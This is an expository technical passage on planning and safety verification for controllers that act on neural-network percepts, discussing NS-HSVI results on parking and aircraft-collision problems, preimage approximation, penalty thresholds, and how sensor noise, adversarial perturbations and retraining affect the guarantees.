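In 2023, Yan and colleagues tested their planning algorithm, NS-HSVI, on parking and VerticalCAS, using a Python prototype. They gave it initial beliefs consisting of either a few individual points or one whole region.

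The first parking problem is the 4 by 4 area with one parking spot and 16 labels. The second is an 8 by 8 area with four obstacles and 64 labels, and a network with 15 hidden neurons was trained for it. Both problems used a discount factor of 0.8, and the algorithm had to bring its bounds within 0.001 of each other.

Each of the nine VerticalCAS networks has three inputs, a hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and nine outputs. The researchers computed a table of good advisories, then trained the networks to imitate it. Only one network is active at a time, so each preimage can be computed separately. This takes nine times as much computation as one network with 16 neurons, but far less than a single network with all 144 would take.

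The pilot does not have to follow the advice. The agent's local state records the previous advisory and a level of trust from 1 to 4, which rises when the pilot complies and otherwise falls with probability one half. Combined with the nine percepts, these local states give the 324 observations mentioned earlier. The agent receives a penalty of 1,000 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically during the last second before they lose horizontal separation. The discount factor is 0.75 and the required accuracy is 0.1. The pilot can choose among 3 accelerations in one version and 15 in the other.

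The last column of the table counts the regions in all the alpha-functions together.

| Problem | Initial belief | Seconds | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking 4 by 4, no obstacle | 3 points | 32.7 | 80,494 |
| | 5 points | 36.3 | 42,224 |
| | 1 region | 99.1 | 36,467 |
| Parking 8 by 8, four obstacles | 3 points | 1,820 | 1,410,799 |
| | 5 points | 1,337 | 547,753 |
| | 1 region | 2,075 | 550,685 |
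| VerticalCAS, 3 actions | 4 points | 228 | 154,009 |
| | 5 points | 476 | 278,447 |
| | 6 points | 1,467 | 868,257 |
| | 1 region | 995 | 22,919 |
| VerticalCAS, 15 actions | 4 points | 184 | 32,387 |
| | 5 points | 358 | 30,003 |
| | 6 points | 127 | 19,218 |
| | 1 region | 2,419 | 21,102 |

The number of regions depends far more on the search than on the network. The 4 by 4 partition started with 62 polygons, but the planner ended up with tens of thousands of regions because each update adds another function with its own cuts. Searching from more points does not always take more work, since the search in the 8 by 8 problem took 174 passes from three points and 119 from five.

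Region beliefs usually took longer because each update has to move, intersect and measure polyhedra. In the 8 by 8 problem, a pass took about 35 seconds with a region and about 11 seconds with points.

The version of VerticalCAS with 15 actions was often faster than the one with 3. Yan and colleagues explain that they started the 15-action version closer to the loss of separation, so the agent could reach fewer states. Comparing the two versions therefore does not show how computation time grows with the number of actions.

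The computation took 21 to 39 times as long for the 8 by 8 area as for the 4 by 4 area with an obstacle. The network had only one more neuron, but the area was four times as large and the route to the parking spot was much longer. In the larger area, the optimal value from all three initial beliefs was about 343.6, the value of collecting the reward from the twelfth move onwards. In the smaller area without obstacles, the vehicle needed three or four moves from most starts. A discount factor closer to 1 also lengthened the computation, because it gives later rounds more weight.

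After planning for the 8 by 8 problem, the agent took between 158 and 474 seconds in total to load the functions, choose actions and update its beliefs, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

The published bounds for VerticalCAS are less precise than the stated accuracy. The upper bound was 0 in all eight cases, while the lower bounds ranged from −1.24 to −0.07, so only one pair was within 0.1. The gaps are small compared with a penalty of 1,000, but these runs do not demonstrate the convergence stated in the theorem. The parking bounds were closer together, with gaps of at most 0.013 on values between about 340 and 2,400.

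Yan and colleagues also examined the flight paths. In the version with 15 actions, the pilot followed the advisories in at most a third of cases, and never in two of the four tests. The pilot usually descended faster than advised at first and more gently later, and every strategy they observed moved the aircraft away from the collision zone. They conclude that the low figures do not mean the advisories were bad, since many different manoeuvres avoid a collision equally well.

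### What happens when the initial belief is slightly wrong

A vehicle rarely starts exactly where its planner assumed. To test how much this matters, Yan and colleagues shifted the points of the initial belief in random directions and used the stored alpha-functions to calculate a lower bound for the new belief. They averaged the results over 100 shifts at each of several distances.

The functions for a region took longer to compute than those for points, but their average bounds were at least as high at every distance and in every problem plotted. Both are lower bounds, so the higher one is closer to the true value. A likely reason for the higher bounds is that a planner that starts from a region has to calculate good values for the whole region, including the places where the shifted points land.

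They also compared NS-HSVI with SARSOP, a fast solver for finite POMDPs that concentrates on the beliefs an agent reaches when it acts well. From a few initial points, the agent can reach only finitely many states in a given number of moves. For the 4 by 4 parking problem without obstacles, the researchers built one finite model from all the states reachable within 4 moves and another from all those reachable within 6, and ran SARSOP on both. They then shifted the initial points and assigned each shifted point the value of the nearest state in the finite model.

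SARSOP was faster because it does not work with polyhedra. For small shifts, NS-HSVI's lower bounds were at least as high as SARSOP's, because its updates assign values to whole regions, which usually include a slightly shifted point. SARSOP's results also depended strongly on how many moves the finite model covered, because a model that covers too few can leave out the states where the vehicle receives its reward.

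The comparison doesn't test planning on a regular grid, with or without sets of percepts, because SARSOP received the exact states reachable from the initial points. The problem's states were also unusually easy to list in full, since the vehicle could reach every cell within 6 moves and longer runs added no new states. And an agent that notices the shift could build a new finite model from its actual position, as the researchers did when they used SARSOP to calculate the optimal values for the comparison. NS-HSVI's advantage matters when there is no time to plan again, or when a problem has too many reachable states to list.

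### What a test with 16 labels can show

In the parking experiments, the whole procedure worked on a trained network. The software computed the exact preimage, refined it during planning and brought the two bounds close together, even though the network's labels did not follow straight grid lines.

But they are a mild test of perception. The 16 labels divide the area into cells about as wide as the distance the vehicle moves in one round, so the agent knows roughly where it is from each percept. A classifier with three labels for a much larger space leaves the agent far more uncertain, and its later percepts depend on differences in state that the current percept does not capture. The parking network also takes the coordinates directly as input, so its 14 neurons only have to separate squares in a plane. A camera network has to find the position in an image first.

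*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, by the same group, uses a classifier trained on real data. It has only three labels, for a pedestrian who is unlikely, likely or very likely to cross, and its boundaries are irregular. For instance, it mostly returns "unlikely" when the pedestrian stands still or moves away from the road, but its answer also depends on how far away the pedestrian was when first seen. The group computed this network's exact preimage too, but the network's inputs are four coordinates for the pedestrian's position in two successive video frames. A separate program has to find the pedestrian in the images, and the model does not include that program's errors.

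### Larger networks and images

Approximate methods have since handled networks much too large for the exact method. Zhang and colleagues applied theirs to a controller that guides one aircraft into position near another and has eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For the widest range of inputs they tried, an inner approximation with 677 polyhedra covered 75 per cent of the preimage after 590 seconds. A planner using this result would have to treat the remaining quarter as uncertain.

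Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, improved the procedure. Their program, PREMAP2, chooses the neuron whose split should remove the most error, and uses each split to tighten the limits on earlier layers as well as later ones. It covered 96 per cent of a VerticalCAS preimage in 0.8 seconds. On a moon-landing controller, it reached 75 per cent in 30 seconds, while the older program, also restricted to neuron splits, reached only 49 per cent in ten minutes. On the controller with 256 neurons per layer, PREMAP2 reached only 47 per cent in ten minutes.

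Björklund and colleagues also worked with convolutional networks that classify traffic signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels and have 28,800 neurons in the first layer alone. They kept most of each image fixed and let the pixels in a patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels take any value, as if someone had put a sticker on the sign. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 reached the target of 90 per cent coverage in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the older program.

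*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate preimages while training a network as a safety certificate. A safety certificate is a function that proves a system safe if the function satisfies certain conditions everywhere. The method finds the inputs where the conditions fail and uses them for further training. A separate verifier then checks the finished certificate, so the final proof does not depend on the approximation.

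The results on traffic signs do not yet give a planner the percept boundaries of a camera-based vehicle. When a car moves forward, almost every pixel changes, and the changes are linked because all the pixels come from the same scene. A preimage in pixel space is the set of images that produce a label, and no camera will ever take most of those images. To find which positions produce that label, a planner still needs a camera model like those in the previous section.

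## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

The three views also differ in what a finished proof covers. A plan built on the network's actual percept regions remains valid even where the network's percepts are wrong, because the planner's model includes those mistakes. The plan loses this protection if the network receives wrong input or is retrained. Even a valid bound on reward may not rule out a collision.

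### When the network is wrong about the world

Suppose an engineer trained the car's network to return "near" on the last unit of road, from 3 onwards, but the network learned to switch at 3.3. A planner that computes the percept regions finds the switch at 3.3, so it predicts "far" at 3.1, even though the engineer intended "near". It correctly calculates that 30 per cent of starts are fatal under the fixed rule. It can also work around the mistake, for example with the earlier policy, in which the car stays after its third move even if it perceives "far".

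A planner that relies on the intended labels lacks this protection. Its cells fit the intended boundary at 3 exactly, so it classifies every start as safe, although 30 per cent of them end in a crash. Some finer grids corrected the same error in the midpoint grid of width 1, but no finer grid helps here, because the labels come from the engineer's specification instead of the network.

Including the mistakes makes the bound valid, but the value may still be low. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* illustrates this with a pursuer that chases an evader in a square of side 3, divided into a 3 by 3 grid of cells. The pursuer's network takes its own coordinates and returns a cell. The evader knows both positions, while the pursuer has only its percept and a belief about where the evader is. The pursuer earns 100 in every round in which both are actually in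 the same cell, and the game continues after a capture.

The researchers trained a precise network and a coarser one whose learned cells fit the intended squares poorly. The exact preimages consisted of 48 and 50 polygons, so the number of polygons doesn't show which network is better.

In a simulation with the coarse network, the pursuer started in cell E but perceived G. One move later it was in B but perceived A. In A, the rules forbid moving left or down, because either move would take the pursuer out of the square. The wrong percept therefore ruled out moves that are possible from some other cells, and the pursuer explored less of the square. The evader exploited this by moving to A or I and staying there, since the pursuer would not visit those cells. At times the pursuer's perceived cell nearly matched the area where the evader probably was, but the pursuer did not capture the evader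 because its true position was elsewhere.

The planner's bounds account for all of this. For the coarse network with β = 0.99, the value is between 34.97 and 35.97, about a third of the reward for one immediate capture. The paper describes the pursuer's performance as considerably worse than with the precise network, but it gives no value for the precise network at the same β. The experiment also did not include a planner that assumes the intended grid. Such a planner would have relied on moves that the coarse network rules out.

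This protection also depends on how the modeller defines the goal. Captures depend on the players' true positions, so a wrong percept cannot produce a false capture. In the parking problem, however, a wrong percept can trigger the parking reward.

### Late detection at a pedestrian crossing

In the same paper's pedestrian example, the vehicle approaches the crossing at up to 30 kilometres per hour and can brake or accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The researchers computed strategies for the vehicle and simulated them with a pedestrian who always crosses.

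In one simulation the network detected the pedestrian's intention early, and the vehicle avoided a crash. From another starting point it detected the intention much later, and the researchers could not find a strategy that was always safe. At 30 kilometres per hour, the vehicle travels about 2.5 metres in each 0.3-second round and needs about 11.6 metres to stop. The model covers pedestrians up to 10 metres ahead, so a delay of a few rounds can remove every safe option. A planner designed for timely predictions would have relied on the vehicle braking at a point when the real network still returned "unlikely".

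The result does not rule out a safe strategy. The paper lists bounds for three pedestrian problems, and none had converged after two hours. The bounds correspond to a reward of 200 for every round without a crash, so with β = 0.7 a vehicle that never crashes earns 666.67. In the two problems with this β, the upper bound was still 666.67, while the lower bounds were 620.54 and 526.34. The researchers had chosen initial beliefs from which the vehicle should be able to avoid a crash, so a longer search might have found a strategy that does so.

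### Why a good value does not prove safety

Yan and colleagues added an obstacle to the 4 by 4 parking area and started the vehicle from three equally likely points. With a penalty of 1,000 for hitting the obstacle, the plan could move the vehicle up from all three points and risk a collision, because later parking rewards could outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of 5,000, every path avoided the obstacle. The plan then began with "left", which moved the vehicle from only one of the points because the edge of the area blocked it at the other two. In the 8 by 8 area, a penalty of 1,000 was enough for the plotted paths to avoid all four obstacles.

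The necessary penalty depends on the layout. Suppose the direct route to the spot takes three moves and passes through the obstacle after the first move, while a detour takes five moves. With β = 0.8, parking after three moves is worth 2,560 and parking after five is worth 1,638. A penalty of 1,000 in the first round is 800 after discounting, so the direct route is still worth 1,760 and the planner chooses it. The detour becomes better only if the penalty exceeds 1,152.

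Uncertainty about the position raises this threshold. Suppose the direct route hits the obstacle from only one of five equally likely positions, and the detour takes two extra moves from all of them. The expected penalty from a collision is then a fifth as large, so the collision penalty has to exceed 5,760 for the vehicle to take the detour.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient penalty for an agent that knows its state and moves without randomness. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays C in every round. Let r and R be the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and let H be the largest number of rounds between an action that makes failure inevitable and the failure itself. Such an action earns at most R for H rounds and −C from then on, while a safe action allows the agent to earn at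 least r in every round. Comparing the two discounted totals gives the condition

C > (R − r)/βᴴ − R.

With rewards between 0 and 1,000 and β = 0.8, C must exceed 250 if H is 1, and about 8,300 if H is 10. The penalty must be larger for a later failure because discounting weakens it more. The formula does not apply directly to the parking problem, where the vehicle is penalized only while it is inside the obstacle and can then drive on to the reward.

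*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under its conditions, a large enough finite penalty always exists and raising it further does no harm. It also notes that the smallest such penalty is often impossible to compute. The proof assumes that movement is deterministic and that the controller knows the state. An agent that acts on percepts may have no single penalty that is large enough for all its beliefs. In the detour example, the smallest sufficient penalty is 1,152 divided by the probability of a collision, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

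Massiani and colleagues measure risk as βᵗ if the system fails in round t, and as 0 if it never fails. A safe controller therefore has a risk of exactly 0, but a bound on value with some tolerance cannot establish this. With a penalty of 5,000, β = 0.8 and a tolerance of 0.001, a collision that is certain to happen in round 70 lowers the value by only 0.0008, so a plan that leads to it can still meet the accuracy requirement.

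A bound on value limits the probability of a collision if the collision penalty is the only reward in the model. In the aircraft problem, the penalty is 1,000 and β is 0.75. A policy worth at least −1.24, the weakest of the published lower bounds, has at most a 2.2 per cent chance of a collision within ten rounds, but the limit rises to 39 per cent for twenty rounds.

A verifier has to establish safety separately, by proving that the finished strategy avoids the unsafe part of the state space. Yan and colleagues mention this as a further step. When movement is deterministic and the belief consists of three points, there are only three runs, so the verifier can settle the question by following each one until the vehicle parks. But this proves nothing about a vehicle that starts slightly to one side of those points.

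If the vehicle can start anywhere in a region, the verifier moves the region forward and splits it by percept, as in a belief update, but it keeps every piece and applies the strategy's next action to each. It checks whether the true positions in any piece overlap the obstacle, because a percept may be wrong. To cover unlimited time, it must also show that every piece ends in a set that the vehicle never leaves, such as the positions of a parked vehicle. The earlier policy of advancing three times and then staying passes this check for all starts from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

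### When the state does not fix the percept

Yan and colleagues assume that the same state always produces the same percept. In the parking experiments this holds because the network receives the vehicle's true coordinates, but a real vehicle would have to measure its position, and the measurement could be wrong.

The assumption fails even for a camera that works perfectly. Peper and colleagues describe an image as o = g(s, e), where s is the state of the system and e is a random draw of environmental conditions, such as lighting.

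Adding e to the state restores the assumption. Suppose the car's network switches at 3.3 in bright light and at 3.6 at dusk. A planner can use a separate copy of the road for each kind of light and divide each copy at its own boundary. If the fixed policy has to be safe in both, the car must start at a position whose fractional part is at least 0.6, so 40 per cent of starts are safe. A planner given only the bright-light boundary would classify 70 per cent as safe.

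The guarantee holds only if the planner's model includes every factor that changes the percept and the rules by which those factors change. An omission can invalidate the proof without changing any of its calculations.

### Noise and adversarial perturbations near a boundary

Sensor error can put the network's input on the other side of a percept boundary from the car's true position. Suppose the car is at 3.32 and its sensor reads 3.28. The network returns "far", as it should for that input, and the car advances to 4.32 and crashes. The exact partition classified this start as safe on the assumption that the network would receive 3.32.

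A car that has stopped near the boundary faces this risk again in every round. Suppose the car stands at 3.34 and the sensor makes a new error each round, equally likely to be anything between −0.05 and 0.05. The chance of a reading below 3.3 is then 10 per cent in each round, and a single such reading makes the car drive off the road. After ten rounds, the chance that the car is still on the road is 35 per cent.

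An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to alter the network's label. If an attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.05, the car at 3.34 crashes in the first round. The average error is irrelevant here because the attacker can pick the most harmful shift every time.

Adding a margin around the boundary restores a weaker guarantee. If no error exceeds 0.05, the network always returns "far" when the car is below 3.25 and "near" when it is at 3.35 or beyond. Between these points, the planner allows for either percept, much as Reissig and colleagues give a state two symbols to allow for measurement error. It can then certify 65 per cent of starts as safe and 25 per cent as fatal, leaving 10 per cent undecided. This guarantee covers fewer starts than the one for the exact partition, and it holds only while errors stay within 0.05.

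The algorithm of Yan and colleagues requires one percept per region, so the margin does not fit into it directly. A modeller could instead treat the attacker as the fully informed opponent in the one-sided game and let it choose from finitely many shifts, such as −0.05, 0 and 0.05. For each shift, the percept is again a fixed function of the state, and the boundaries stay straight. However, these three shifts do not cover the values between them. If the network had a very narrow "far" region inside the "near" area, a shift of 0.02 might land in it while all three missed it.

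For images, a margin measured in metres is not enough. Changing some pixels can create an image that the camera would not take from any position of the car, so the effect of the change can't be bounded by a distance. A verifier would have to show that the label stays the same under every permitted pixel change to every image the camera might take.

In one test, Yan and colleagues shifted the initial belief, but the model still computed every later percept from the exact state. The test therefore does not show how a plan performs with a noisy sensor.

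### What retraining invalidates

Yan and colleagues compute the percept partition offline for a trained network, so it is specific to that network's weights. Any later training can move the partition's boundaries. If the car's retrained network switches at 3.4 instead of 3.3, a tenth of all starting states change from safe to fatal, but they still count as safe under the old proof.

Replacing the network with a more accurate one can still invalidate a plan. Suppose the new network switches at 3.1, closer to the intended 3. With the fixed rule, every start that was safe before remains safe. But an agent that tracks its position with beliefs still uses the old boundary to update them. If its belief contains only the position 3.2, it expects "far". When the new network returns "near", the update removes that position and leaves the belief empty.

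The planner has to recompute the preimage, which took close to an hour per label for a network of 20 neurons. It then has to recompute everything that depends on the preimage, which in the parking problem includes the reward for the perceived spot, the states in which parking is available, and the rule for switching between spots. The stored alpha-functions and upper bounds also depend on the old percepts, so the planner must recompute them and repeat any safety check. The model of the vehicle's movement and the position of the obstacle stay the same.

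In the aircraft problem, retraining one of the nine networks changes only that network's preimage. But the alpha-functions depend on several future rounds, and a different network may be active in each, so retraining one network can affect values computed for the others.

The other views need less new work. With a grid, the possible movements between cells under each action stay the same, but a verifier has to find each cell's percepts again. With a confusion matrix, researchers can run the new network on their old test images, as long as it was not trained on them. A perception contract can stay as it is, because the safety proof uses only the contract, but researchers have to check whether the new network satisfies it.

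The margin can sometimes keep the old proof valid after retraining. The earlier result, that 65 per cent of starts are safe, holds for any network that returns "far" below 3.25 and "near" from 3.35 onwards, whatever it does in between. A verifier only has to check that the retrained network meets these two conditions. If the engineer uses the margin this way, it no longer covers sensor error.

### Points exactly on a boundary

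The planner must break ties the same way as the network. The car's network returns "near" at exactly 3.3, so a car that starts at 0.3 stops when it reaches 3.3. If the network returned "far" at that point but the planner treated it as "near", the planner would classify a fatal starting position as safe.

The polyhedra in the planner's software can include their edges, so two neighbours may both contain a boundary point. Yan and colleagues rank the regions and assign each boundary point to the highest-ranked one that contains it. If this still leaves a tie, they use a measurable rule, which keeps probabilities well defined. The proof covers these points only if the ranking agrees with the network's own rule.

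Boundary points do not affect the value of a belief spread evenly over a region, but they can affect the value of a belief made of individual points. The planner can avoid the problem by allowing both percepts on the boundary, which amounts to a margin of zero width. A small positive margin is safer, because computers round values such as 3.3 that they cannot store exactly in binary.

The pursuit game's capture rule, as printed, misses some of these points. It assigns a position to column i if i − 1 ≤ x < i, where i is 1, 2 or 3, but the square includes x = 3. An evader at x = 3 is therefore in no cell, so the pursuer could never capture it there.

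### How the three views compare

The table compares the main assumptions and guarantees of the three views, and the failures that their proofs would not reveal.

| View | What it assumes | What it proves | What could fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the percept boundaries | The weights stay fixed, the state determines the percept, and the model of movement is exact. | Bounds on value that include the effects of misperception. Safety requires a separate check. | Sensor error or a missing factor changes the percept, or the plan accepts a collision in return for reward. |
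| Keep a grid and allow every percept in a cell | The verifier finds every percept in each cell, and the model includes every real movement. | Safety from the certified cells, or an upper limit on the probability of failure. | An input error exceeds the margin, or the system moves in a way that the model excludes. |
| Estimate the perception from data | The test data represent the conditions of use, and errors follow the assumed pattern. | An estimated probability of safety, or a bound with a stated confidence. A contract proves safety while the outputs satisfy it. | The network always fails at one position or in one kind of light, errors persist, or conditions change. |

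An agent can detect some of these failures while it is running. If it perceives "near" when every position in its belief should produce "far", the belief update leaves no states, and a designer can have the vehicle stop when this happens. But an error doesn't always empty the belief. Suppose the car is at 3.32, the agent's belief runs from 3.2 to 3.4, and a sensor error produces "far". The agent then keeps the positions below 3.3 and discards its true position, but it doesn't detect the error because some positions remain.
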